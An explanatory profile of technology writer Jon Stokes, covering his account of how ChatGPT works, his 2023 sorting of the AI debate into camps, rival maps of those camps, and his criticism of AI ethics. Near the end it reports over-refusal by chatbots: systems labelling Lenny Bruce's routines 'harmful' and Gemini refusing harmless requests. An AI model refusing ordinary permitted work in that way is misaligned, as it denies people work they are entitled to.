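# Jon Stokes on the camps in the AI debate

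## Who Jon Stokes is and how he explains language models

Jon Stokes is a technology writer and software engineer. He co-founded the technology news site Ars Technica in 1998 and is now co-founder and chief product officer of Symbolic.ai, which sells AI tools to newsrooms and communications departments. He also writes a newsletter at jonstokes.com, where in March 2023 he published an essay sorting the people who argue about AI into camps. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was then a few months old, and many people were forming a view of AI for the first time. The same year, Stokes wrote a long explanation of how ChatGPT works, and his later advice on using such systems fits closely with it.

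### From microprocessors to newsletters

Stokes earned a degree in computer engineering at Louisiana State University and two master's degrees in early Christian history at Harvard Divinity School. He then went to the University of Chicago for doctoral study in the New Testament, according to Big Think's *Jon Stokes*, a biography from his student years there. He was still in graduate school when he and Ken Fisher started Ars Technica. He covered processors for the site under the handle "Hannibal", and in 2007 No Starch Press published his book about them, *Inside the Machine*. The founders sold Ars Technica to the magazine publisher Condé Nast in 2008. Stokes stayed on for a few years, worked as an editor at *Wired* and then moved into programming. He was also chief technology officer of EatApp, a restaurant-booking company in Dubai, and had a job writing and building software for the investor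 Balaji Srinivasan, according to *The Many Lives of Jon Stokes*, an unsigned profile.

The profile also lists Stokes as web editor of *Return*, a magazine about the business and culture of the technology industry. James Poulos, a writer on politics and technology, founded it. *Return* belonged to New Founding, an investment and media company on the American right, until the conservative publisher Blaze Media bought it. New Founding's chief executive, Nate Fischer, said the sale showed how much "aligned business and technology" matters "for the right". Stokes's role at *Return* connects him to politically engaged people, though the profile also credits him with articles in Politico, HuffPost and the *Los Angeles Times*.

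Reletter's directory entry, *jonstokes.com*, lists the subjects of his newsletter, earlier called *doxa*, as "AI/ML, crypto, speech, power." The dates on the newsletter's front page suggest that Stokes paused it from the end of June 2023 until April 2025, so his writing on AI falls into two batches. He wrote the 2023 essays during the first months of public excitement about chatbots, and the 2025 posts after he had been building products with the technology.

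### The terms of the argument

A large language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text in response to what it is given. ChatGPT is a chat service built on one. People often sort those who argue about how such models will affect the world into a few groups, but Stokes's own labels divide them differently.

AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. People often use the term more narrowly to mean concern about existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. AI ethics is research and advocacy on present harms such as bias, discrimination and misinformation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an apparent conflict between these two camps, which had existed for years before open letters, press coverage and quarrels on social media made it widely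 visible. They call the conflict "perceived", which is fair, since one person can worry about both sets of harms. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with fewer restrictions.

Whether a company publishes a model's weights matters to all of them. The weights, also called parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold the model's knowledge and habits. A company can keep them on its own machines and rent out access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies are in circulation, the developer can't recall them or supervise their use. Some people consider this the main attraction of open-weight models, while others consider it the main danger.

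### What ChatGPT is, on his account

Stokes wrote *ChatGPT explained* (2023) for "normies", people with no special knowledge of the field. He complained that people were discussing the chatbot in "unhelpful ways", treating it as a kind of person, and that they lacked a working understanding of its main parts and how those parts fit together. This is an engineer's complaint, because people who picture a little mind in the machine will explain a false answer as a lie or a delusion, which doesn't suggest what to do about it. If they knew the parts, they could ask which of them produced the answer.

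Stokes begins by defining a language model as a function, in the mathematical sense, that takes a structured collection of symbols as input and returns a related structured collection of symbols as output. The symbols may be letters in a word or words in a sentence, but they may also be pixels in an image or frames in a video, so the definition covers image generators too. Even a simple program that reverses the letters of a word meets it. Stokes writes that the hard and expensive part is the word "related", because the more abstract and subtle the relationship, the more technology it takes to capture.

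One of his examples is the contrast between "mature" and "immature" in a conversation about a cat. The contrast most likely concerns physical development, meaning whether the cat is a kitten or fully grown. It could also concern emotional or intellectual development, as when an owner calls a ten-year-old cat immature because it still attacks shoelaces. A fixed rule such as "mature means fully grown" is therefore not enough, and the program has to represent both relationships and give one more weight than the other. If the conversation is about a colleague instead (this variation is not Stokes's), the weights swap. The same problem arises for every concept in a language, each linked to a great many others. Stokes argues that more storage and computing power let a model relate collections of symbols in richer and more complex ways, which is how he explains why large models do better than small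 ones.

Weighted relationships bring in probability, which Stokes explains with an analogy from physics. The electron in a hydrogen atom has no definite position before it is measured, so physicists describe it with a cloud of probabilities, dense in some places and thin in others. Stokes asks the reader to imagine every text the model could produce as a point in such a cloud. Pressing "submit" is like making the measurement, and it produces one of those texts. The cat may be alive or dead in that text, depending on the shape of the cloud and the computer's random number generator.

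The arithmetic behind this is simpler than the physics. A model of this kind writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

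Suppose, with invented figures, that the possible replies to a prompt have a total probability of 0.8 for those in which the cat lives and 0.2 for those in which it dies. If the prompt is run a hundred times, the cat will die in about twenty of the answers. The program works the same way in those twenty cases as in the other eighty, with no malfunction. A different prompt produces different probabilities, so rewording a question can change the answer even when a human reader would call the two questions the same.

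Stokes wants this picture to replace talk of what the model knows. People read some regions of the cloud as "the cat is alive" and neighboring regions as "the cat is dead". Expensive training gave the cloud its shape. The practical question about falsehood is then whether developers can shrink the regions that hold untrue statements, and Stokes also asks whether they should.

Stokes argues that only human beings interpret a text, and that the model has no intention behind its words for a reader to recover. "ChatGPT doesn't think about you," he says. Stokes, who once studied the New Testament, suggests that chatbots may be the first practical use for reader-response theory, the school of literary criticism that locates meaning in what readers do with a text. He says the chat window's design is borrowed from conversations between people, just as a notes app may imitate yellow paper.

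The cloud doesn't give that last step enough support. Describing outputs as draws from a probability distribution doesn't explain how the function arrives at the probabilities. One could also assign probabilities to a person's next sentence without settling whether the person thinks. The cloud does establish the narrower point that a fluent first-person answer is not, by itself, evidence of a settled belief. Stokes was later less dismissive. The profile quotes him as writing that models trained to predict the next token can reason and solve problems if people ask in the right way, and that this is "not a parlor trick".

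The last part of Stokes's explanation is the token window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Using a model does not change its weights, so it retains nothing between requests. ChatGPT seems to remember a conversation because the software appends each new exchange to the old ones and feeds them all back into the model. Stokes calls the window a "shared, mutable state", which the user and the model build up together and which contains all the information the model has about that user. He looked forward to a planned window of 32,000 tokens, which would have room for customer-service histories or chapters of a book. Windows have since grown far larger, and OpenAI has given ChatGPT a memory that lasts from one chat to the next. This part of his account still holds, because saved notes of that kind have to enter the window before the model can use them.

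### Managing the window

If the weights are fixed, an ordinary user controls only the contents of the context window. Stokes restarted the newsletter in April 2025 with two posts on doing "real work" with language models. The second is about managing context, meaning everything that goes into the window along with the request. The profile quotes his rule of thumb that the value of the output rises with the quality of the context along a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve. Taken literally, that means a few scraps of background barely help, then each relevant document or clear instruction improves the result a good deal, and eventually further polishing adds almost nothing. He is describing his experience. Neither "value" nor "quality" has a unit, and the rule can't be used to predict where the steep part of the curve begins for a given job.

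In the profile, Stokes also adapts the statisticians' proverb that all models are wrong but some are useful: "All generative AI outputs are just demos, but some demos are useful." A demo works once, in front of an audience, and may not work the next time. For Stokes, real work means cycling rapidly through many tiny demos and keeping the useful ones. This follows naturally from the 2023 picture, because if each answer is one draw from a cloud, it makes sense to draw often, check each result and improve the input before drawing again.

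In June 2025 Stokes wrote about using Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. He had spent hours and "many hundreds of dollars" collecting product requirements, work plans and revisions of revisions. He compares the process to a roguelike, a type of computer game that generates a new maze for each attempt and usually sends a player who dies back to the beginning. He seems to mean that each session with the model is a fresh run, and the documents are the treasure that makes the next run go better. The post's subtitle is "Claude and I drifted apart, and it turns out it was my fault." It jokingly talks about Claude as if it were a person, which he had warned the normies against, but as usual he looked for the fault in what he had done.

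### AI in the newsroom

Stokes founded Symbolic.ai with Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay. In Blaze Media's *No slop without a slog* (2025), he describes news production in large organizations as an industrial process in which a story accumulates inefficiencies as it passes through many phases and hands. Much published news, he says, already comes from reporters with a dozen browser tabs open, repackaging existing information to attract clicks. AI could free such a reporter to telephone a source or write something deeper. It could also lead an editor to demand "80 more pieces of the same shallow content", or to lay off half the newsroom and push the rest harder. He hopes newsrooms will use AI for deeper reporting, and says the choice is their responsibility. Similarly, he is happy for his children to automate a pointless email, but then asks what they did with the time.

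Stokes compares the ethical question to the one about industrial farming, where people ask whether the product is good and nutritious, and adds, "I guess I'm implicated in that." The admission is to his credit, but leaving the choice to newsrooms somewhat understates the toolmaker's responsibility. Publishers buy productivity tools under financial pressure, and they can use the hour a tool saves to make a phone call or to cut staff.

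The company's largest publicly announced customer so far is News Corp, the media group founded by Rupert Murdoch. On 15 January 2026 the company announced, in *Symbolic.ai Partners with News Corp to Deploy AI Publishing Platform*, that it would first deploy its software at Dow Jones Newswires, a financial news service which has the same owner as *The Wall Street Journal*. The software transcribes audio, extracts information from documents, helps with writing and checks claims against research material and other sources. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, praised the Symbolic team's "sincere appreciation of provenance", meaning where information comes from.

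The productivity figures come from the company, which claims that the platform cuts production time by more than half and that early use at Newswires brought gains of "as much as 90%" on complex research tasks. The 90% is the best result, and the announcement gives neither the typical result nor the method of measurement. The figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that a task takes 90% less time, which would cut an hour's research to six minutes, or that a reporter gets through 90% more work per hour, which would cut it to about 32. The company also promises revenue growth from "more and higher value content", which covers both of the futures Stokes described.

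When the partnership with News Corp was announced, Newswires was the company's only team to have officially made Symbolic a core part of its work, according to a report by Ben Sherry of the business magazine *Inc.* quoted in *Dow Jones strikes deal with AI company* (Roush, 2026). Other newsrooms had access and would decide case by case. Wenig called the deal a "watershed moment" and the industry "technologically conservative".

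In April 2026 Stokes's old publication, Ars Technica, introduced public rules in *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026) that let staff use AI tools with supervision but do not let AI write the stories. Symbolic's product, by contrast, does help with drafting. The company listed drafting among the product's uses in October 2026, when it offered six months of free access to journalists who had lost their jobs, according to Editor and Publisher's *Symbolic.ai offers free access to journalists out of work*.

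Stokes helps run a company that needs newsrooms to buy AI, so he has a commercial interest in its adoption. Rules that made language models scarcer or more expensive could hurt that business, and his arguments against such rules deserve to be read with that interest in mind, as well as on their merits. It is unclear whether he already had a stake in the industry in March 2023, when he sorted AI's critics and enthusiasts into camps. The profile dates his work at Symbolic from 2022, but Mugglehead, a business news site, says only that the company was founded in the "early 2020s".

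## How his 2023 essay sorts the people arguing about AI

Stokes had spent some weeks on a draft called "AI Safety: An Ethnography" when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. In it, the institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Stokes rebuilt his draft around the letter, and *AI Safety* (2023) came out on 30 March. In the first half, he argues that the letter's demand makes little sense while nobody can measure how powerful a system is. The second half is the ethnography. He warns readers that the piece is spicy, and several of his names for the camps are insults.

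### AI safety as a scissor

Stokes calls AI safety a "scissor", an idea that splits an existing group into people strongly for it and people strongly against it. The term comes from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. Stokes thinks people come to AI with loyalties from older political fights and begin by working out which side is correct. Then they notice that AI doesn't fit those fights. Some rearrange their allegiances around AI itself, while others keep their old ones, which he calls choosing to "tweet through it".

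In Stokes's example from that same day, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist whom Stokes describes as "gender critical", was backing Gary Marcus, a psychologist whom Stokes calls a "woke AI ethicist", in an argument about the letter. They were arguing against a far-left account that feared rule by technocrats. Stokes, who describes himself as anti-woke, was cheering for the far-left account.

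He also thinks AI safety is an unusual scissor, because nobody has seen the thing in dispute, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. People who want to ban assault weapons have at least seen guns they are sure fit the description. With AGI, each person has to imagine the machine and then react to what they imagined as a friend or an enemy. In a mock dialogue, Stokes and his opponent get nowhere because they are judging different things. The opponent starts from a chatbot's instructions for robbing a bank and is soon talking about nuclear weapons, while Stokes is thinking of some Snoop Dogg memes he made with AI.

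### The safetyists, and Stokes among them

Stokes uses "AI safetyists" for people who express some worry about AI safety, whether or not they want AI slowed down. He counts himself as one, and he divides the group by what its members fear.

The "language police" camp worries that language models will print offensive words or help people spread disinformation, send phishing messages and manipulate the public on a large scale. Stokes puts Marcus in this camp, along with most of the media and university campaigners on disinformation and diversity who don't work closely with AI.

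The "x-riskers" fear extinction. Stokes first describes them as "absolutely convinced" that humanity is doomed the moment an AGI arrives. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. He finds others among the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In an update dated 30 March, he accepted the objection that many x-riskers see doom as a significant possibility and think that is enough to justify slowing or stopping work on AGI. One plausible way of surviving is enough to refute the claim that doom is certain, but the moderate case multiplies a modest probability by an enormous loss, so it can hold despite considerable doubt that doom will happen.

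According to Stokes, the language police and the x-riskers are old enemies who find each other's fears silly, but they had temporarily allied because both wanted AI regulated or slowed.

The "Chernobylists", named after the nuclear disaster, worry about people connecting models they don't fully understand to real systems, especially critical ones or ones with weapons. The accident might be sudden, as in a factory, or slow and almost invisible, as when a medical model keeps getting certain drug interactions wrong. Stokes belongs here, and so does David Chapman, a writer who once did AI research. Chapman wants development to slow, but Stokes calls himself "an accelerationist who thinks the answer is to keep building" and to use AI against the disorder it creates. He can be in both camps because the Chernobylists are defined by a fear and the accelerationists by a policy. The combination is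 coherent if one believes that better tools will arrive before the serious accidents do, an argument he leaves "for another day".

Chapman recommended the essay on Twitter the day it came out, calling it an "excellent survey of positions, and the tribes-in-formation adopting them", and remarked that nobody knew what to think about AI. A reader commenting under the essay agreed that some kind of AI Chernobyl was nearly certain, but didn't see why this should compete with fear of extinction, which Stokes had dismissed as "sci-fi nonsense". The reader reckoned that extinction would be at least a million Chernobyls, so it deserved serious attention unless someone could plainly rule it out. The comment shows a weakness in sorting people by the harm they fear, since one person can take both harms seriously.

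### Boomers and Intelligence Deniers

Stokes uses "Boomers" for people of any age who are still at the first step of the process he describes and fit AI into political quarrels they already had. He divides them into a blue tribe and a red tribe. Blue Boomers distrust Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investors Peter Thiel and Elon Musk as capitalists, while red Boomers distrust them as sexual degenerates. Both tribes dislike the three men as longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future. Blue Boomers are also angry that AI is ruining the market for independent art and short fiction, and they suspect it will serve right-wing power. Red Boomers object to pornographic AI images, regard ChatGPT as woke and sometimes wonder whether it is demonic. Stokes doesn't name any Boomers, and he says little about what they want done.

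Stokes describes the Intelligence Deniers as a small clique with followers in the media and universities, and he names two members, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. He argues that someone who believes IQ is a racist fiction and every attempt to measure intelligence serves oppression can't usefully join a discussion about measuring machine intelligence. He says the Deniers expect no real innovation, regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for statistical trickery, and reject technical fixes for biased models because they want to reform society as a whole.

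Part of this matches what Bender has since published. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its first use, in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project whose organizers needed one name for several unrelated problems. The term now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and generate text, and Bender argues that grouping them makes them look like one technology. Bender also considers the assumption that machines can compute intelligence unfounded. But a person can accept all of this without having an opinion on IQ tests. Stokes's label describes a conclusion fairly well but also attributes a motive for it, which is much harder to show.

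He expected this camp to shrink through infighting and move to the fringes as the models improved. The models did improve, but Bender hasn't changed position. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call even qualified acceptance of such systems an "untenable middle ground". The attitude may also have spread well beyond a clique. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that the left as a movement has talked itself into hating, mocking and ignoring AI, and quotes the magazine *n+1* calling the word "intelligence" the industry's foremost marketing feat. Others may dispute this generalization, since Kagan-Kans is criticizing the left, but it is hard to reconcile with a shrinking camp.

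### What does the sorting

Stokes uses a different test for each camp, so the camps overlap. He defines safetyists by a fear, Boomers by a habit of reasoning from old loyalties, and Intelligence Deniers by a belief about intelligence together with a refusal to drop old allegiances. He admits that blue Boomers and language police have a great deal in common, but distinguishes the language police by their jobs in media and academia, where he says they are paid to tell people which words to avoid.

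Stokes doesn't give his own side, the accelerationists, an entry. He introduces their online movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), mainly in a closing prediction about where everyone else will end up. He thinks most of the camps will merge into "Butlerians", named after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. He counts the Intelligence Deniers as Butlerians already, and expects the Boomers and most safetyists to join them, either out of conviction or because they also want AI slowed. He expects the rest to be e/acc, and encourages readers to learn the sides so that they can pick one.

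Stokes may group the language police with the x-riskers partly because of his own position in the debate. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an AI safety researcher complains that the ethics camp mistakes safety people for accelerationists, while accelerationists mistake them for ethicists. Stokes acknowledges that the language police and the x-riskers are enemies, but he still puts them in one category.

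### A rival map

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, offers a more historical map, first given as a talk to new AI journalists. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that its funder, Coefficient Giving, is a major player in the story. To count as a tribe in this guide, people must see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or forums. The last condition makes a great difference. Stokes can make a camp out of a worry, but Justen requires institutions. The nearest matches between the two maps are rough:

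| Stokes's label | Nearest group in Justen's guide | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Language police | Ethics & Bias | Justen traces the group to research on biased facial recognition and sentencing software |
| Chernobylists | None | Stokes describes a shared worry, with no organization behind it |
| X-riskers | AI safety | Justen's group has grown to include people worried about job loss and concentrated power |
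| Blue-tribe Boomers | Bluesky AI | Justen describes a left-leaning coalition that absorbed the Ethics & Bias camp |
| Red-tribe Boomers | MAGA base | Justen describes an organized force with influence in the White House |
| Intelligence Deniers | Ethics & Bias | Gebru is prominent on both maps, but Justen doesn't mention views on IQ |
| e/acc | e/acc, later the Tech Right | Justen gives the movement a doctrine and a history |

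The red Boomers, whom Stokes described as not yet having thought the matter through, have changed most. According to Justen, allies of the White House adviser David Sacks tried in July 2025 to pass a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the moratorium failed 99 to 1. A similar mix of people supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose backers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the campaign group Pause AI. Stokes was right that people with little else in common would unite to restrain AI. But "Butlerian" is too strong a word for them, because the declaration is about keeping humans in charge of AI, and people can want that without wanting to get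 rid of AI.

### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is harder to fit into Stokes's two final sides. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement, which came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and using its reputation for safety to court investors. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

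People from nearly every part of Stokes's map signed. Marcus and Miller, his unlikely ally of 2023, both did. So did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Guillaume Verdon, who started e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The chief executive of the Authors Guild also signed, which recalls the blue Boomers' complaint about art and fiction. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

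If the debate had only two sides, Butlerians and accelerationists, Soares and Verdon should have been on opposite ones. They could agree on the statement because it concerns the conduct of one company, and different camps had different grievances against that company. The phrase about self-serving regulation seems to have helped. Justen's guide records an accelerationist complaint that established companies such as Anthropic use talk of safety to win rules that hurt small firms and open-source developers. According to Constantin's report, the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Both complaints fit that phrase. The statement had the opposite effect of a scissor, which splits people who are used to agreeing.

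The statement also divides people whom Stokes grouped together as x-riskers. Justen describes Anthropic as a "flashpoint" within the AI safety tribe, where people close to Yudkowsky tend to see it as hypocritical and those close to Coefficient Giving tend to see it as a cautious company that might avert disaster. Stokes's labels still help in guessing why a given person signed, but they don't predict well who would sign.

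The prominent names on the statement's site did not include Bender or Gebru, which fits Stokes's picture of an isolated clique. But they did include Émile P. Torres, who has written with Gebru against the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI, so the isolation is at most partial.

### The missing quadrant

Eight days before the statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) divided the field differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One axis of their chart measures how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other measures how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and sluggish organizations.

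People who believe in the power and ignore the bottlenecks are technological determinists. They include many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they also assume that its capabilities will decide everything. People in the opposite camp treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. They use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask whether drug testing itself could become faster.

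This chart puts x-riskers and many accelerationists in the same corner, although Stokes put them at opposite ends of the debate. He had noticed the likeness himself, writing that at a party he couldn't tell e/acc people from effective altruists without asking about AI. Kapoor and colleagues have no obvious place among his camps. They worry about AI risks, so they are safetyists of some kind, probably closest to Chernobylism. But they emphasize reforming institutions and making society more resilient, while Chapman wants to slow down and Stokes wants to keep building.

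They had little place in Justen's guide either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had rejected both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as a separate species. Justen judged that their view hadn't become a tribe because nobody was holding conferences, lobbying or spending millions on it. That judgment may need revising, since the 2026 article announces a nonprofit research organization.

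### Whether camps mislead

Bristow and colleagues object to dividing the field into an ethics camp and a safety camp. They note that political scientists have long seen sorting opinions into exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict, because it makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves less room for people with mixed views. It also reduces the number of "surprising validators", people who admit that the other side is right about something and so help each side understand the other. They fear that talk of two camps could become self-fulfilling.

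Bristow and colleagues list many questions on which people differ, such as whether intelligence can be quantified, whether companies gain from talk of extinction and whether open models will pose a serious risk. Nine such questions, answered yes or no, allow 512 combinations, so a map with six or seven camps can be accurate only if most people's answers fall into a few common combinations. They accept that some answers may go together, but point to many people whose combinations fit neither stereotype.

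Readers can stereotype seven groups as easily as two, and Stokes's labels encourage this, especially "language police" and "Intelligence Deniers". Justen, who chose the word "tribe" so that it wouldn't sound like a compliment, at least ends by asking readers not to join one, while Stokes tells them to choose a camp. He also forecasts a conflict between Butlerians and accelerationists, which returns to the kind of binary that Bristow and colleagues warn about.

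The objection is weaker against the rest of his essay. Bristow and colleagues themselves reproduce several maps of the debate as examples that go beyond the two stereotypes, and Stokes's account of the safetyists also goes beyond them. He shows that people who support the same policy may fear different things, and that he and Chapman share a fear but disagree about the policy. An accelerationist who takes deadly accidents seriously is also well placed to be a surprising validator.

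## His criticism of AI ethics as control over what models say

Stokes was arguing with AI ethicists two years before he mapped the camps in the AI debate. In an essay for his newsletter, then called *doxa*, he responded to a paper by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors. Subrealism's blog post *If A Representation Is "A Bid For Power" Then Google Already Rules* (19 March 2021) reproduces a long passage from the essay and credits "doxa.substack". Stokes accepts most of what he takes the ethicists to be claiming, but complains that everybody already knew it.

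### Google's model and the Colosseum

The argument starts from a loop in which a company trains a model on what a society has written, and the model learns that society's hierarchy along with its grammar. When a company as large as Google releases the model to a huge public, the model tends to strengthen that hierarchy. Stokes abbreviates this to "status quo => model => status quo". He says Cathy O'Neil covered it well in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and he borrows the phrase "an engine, not a camera" from the title of Donald MacKenzie's earlier book on financial models.

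Unlike a camera, which only records a place, a lending model can change it (the example isn't Stokes's). Suppose the model learns from old records that banks rarely lent to people in one district. It turns down the next applicants, some businesses there fail because they can't get credit, and the following year's records make the district look even riskier.

Stokes, who says he trained as a historian, calls it an "age-old truth" that societies have always built big, expensive, public representations of their hierarchy, which help keep that hierarchy in place. He says the Roman Colosseum did this through both its class-based seating and its spectacle, and that Google's language model does it too. In his view, a very big part of AI ethicists' work amounts to restating this point: "That's the tweet... and the paper... and the conference... and the discipline."

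The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't justify dismissing the concern. If the Colosseum did help hold up Roman inequality, a new one with a far larger audience deserves some attention. Romans could also see where the senators sat, but how a model ranks people has to be measured, and much of AI ethics consists of such measurements. Scholars still study the loop, too. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a talk partly prompted by Gebru's work, Zuckerman (2025) calls it the automation of cultural hegemony. Hegemony is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for how a ruling group gets its outlook accepted as common sense. Automating it is new, even though the hegemony itself is old, as Stokes says.

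### What the Parrots paper argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. The largest had grown from 340 million parameters to more than 1.5 trillion in little over two years. The paper first covers the energy and money these models require, then their training data.

Even a very large collection of text can be an unfair sample of humanity. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, by following links that people had posted on Reddit, and a survey had found that about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Bender and colleagues argue that people who are not harmed by their society's racism or misogyny are overrepresented in such data, so a model trained on it reproduces their attitudes. They also warn of "value-lock", in which a model can keep repeating old attitudes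 after society has moved on.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to how words combined in its training data, without any reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, because people can't help reading fluent text as if somebody meant it. The paper argues that harm results when the text repeats biased patterns and readers trust it. This is very close to what Stokes wrote for lay readers in 2023, that only human beings interpret a text. He and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, disagree about what ought to follow from it.

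According to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues want researchers to use smaller, carefully chosen datasets and to involve the people affected early on, rather than rely on state regulation or better algorithms. They also criticize a crude kind of speech control. Engineers had cleaned one well-known dataset by removing every web page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, and Bender and colleagues objected that this also discards pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives.

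Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google's name off it. Gebru left in December 2020, and the two sides still describe the departure differently. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* describes Gebru and a colleague, Margaret Mitchell, as "fired (or declared to have resigned)". The New Republic reported that within about a week, 1,604 Google employees and 2,658 outside supporters had condemned the company's conduct.

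### From an old truth to a charge of censorship

In the 2021 passage Stokes accused the ethicists of repeating themselves, a much milder charge than censorship. By early 2023 he had gone further. In Blaze Media's *Regulating AI won't protect Americans; it's about Big Tech having a monopoly*, he wrote that "everyone from Googlers to Google-hating former Googlers" was constructing reasons to treat model files as contraband, like pirated films or malware. Two of the four reasons he listed concerned copyright and fake pornography. The other two were that people can coax "hate speech" out of a text model and that such models will spread "disinformation" (the quotation marks are his). He thought a ban would need no new law, only an agreement among a few companies such as Apple, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare. A few weeks later he called the people with these worries the "language police".

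The two positions fit together if a costly public representation shapes the social order, as Stokes granted in 2021. Whoever edits the representation then holds some of that power, and an ethicist who asks Google to correct its model is asking for a share of it. Stokes, who studied early Christianity, comes close to saying this in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, an essay from early 2026, where he describes arguments over the last stages of a model's training as "essentially canon debates". People are fighting over which texts to include, who decides, and on what grounds, as they have long fought over libraries and scriptures. The comparison also applies to the Parrots paper, since somebody has to choose the texts for a carefully chosen dataset.

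### Who does the choosing

Stokes claims that somebody must choose what a model says, and that the people choosing do it for political ends. These two claims need separate evidence.

The evidence for the first is in how companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid labelers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those preferences:

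P(labelers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If labelers prefer a polite refusal to an off-color joke in about 73 comparisons out of 100, the reward model will learn to score the refusal one point higher. Further training then pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. The formula does not account for whether the labelers were right. Stokes quotes OpenAI's paper on the method, which says the method aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not with human values in general.

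He has much less evidence for the second claim. He writes that those deciding for billions are "a small handful of unelected people", mostly engineers, probably in their twenties and "very likely adherents of a controversial moral system". This is a guess, and partly a poor one, because the OpenAI paper he quotes describes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom the company found through hiring firms. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, so he has some basis for suspecting the engineers, but he offers no evidence of what those engineers believe.

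Stokes has also changed whom he blames. In 2023 he described the language police and the x-riskers, many of them effective altruists, as old enemies of each other. In the 2026 essay he says effective altruists at the AI companies are "catechizing the bots" with a creed that crosses "woke mores with a utilitarian calculus". Gebru and Bender, who despise effective altruism, no longer figure in his account. If people with such different politics would all produce a chatbot that Stokes finds preachy, their politics may not be the main cause.

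Caution would explain much of this control. Jacob Mchangama and Jules White, in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, reported that leading systems labeled Lenny Bruce's routines "harmful". Bruce was an American comedian who was convicted of obscenity in the 1960s and revered by later comedians. A chatbot that rejects his routines is restricting speech, and Stokes is entitled to object. But a company with no political motive would build the same chatbot if it feared complaints.

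### Gemini's popes and Vikings

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could draw people, then switched it off three weeks later. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that users who asked for the American founding fathers had received Black ones, and users who asked for straight couples had received gay ones. Brown's *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* (2024) recounts that a popular account on X had set off the row with pictures of Vikings, popes and founding fathers that included no white faces. Gemini also drew Black and Asian Nazi soldiers, which a plan to flatter minorities would not easily explain.

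Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users around the world probably don't want to see the same ethnicity every time they ask for someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

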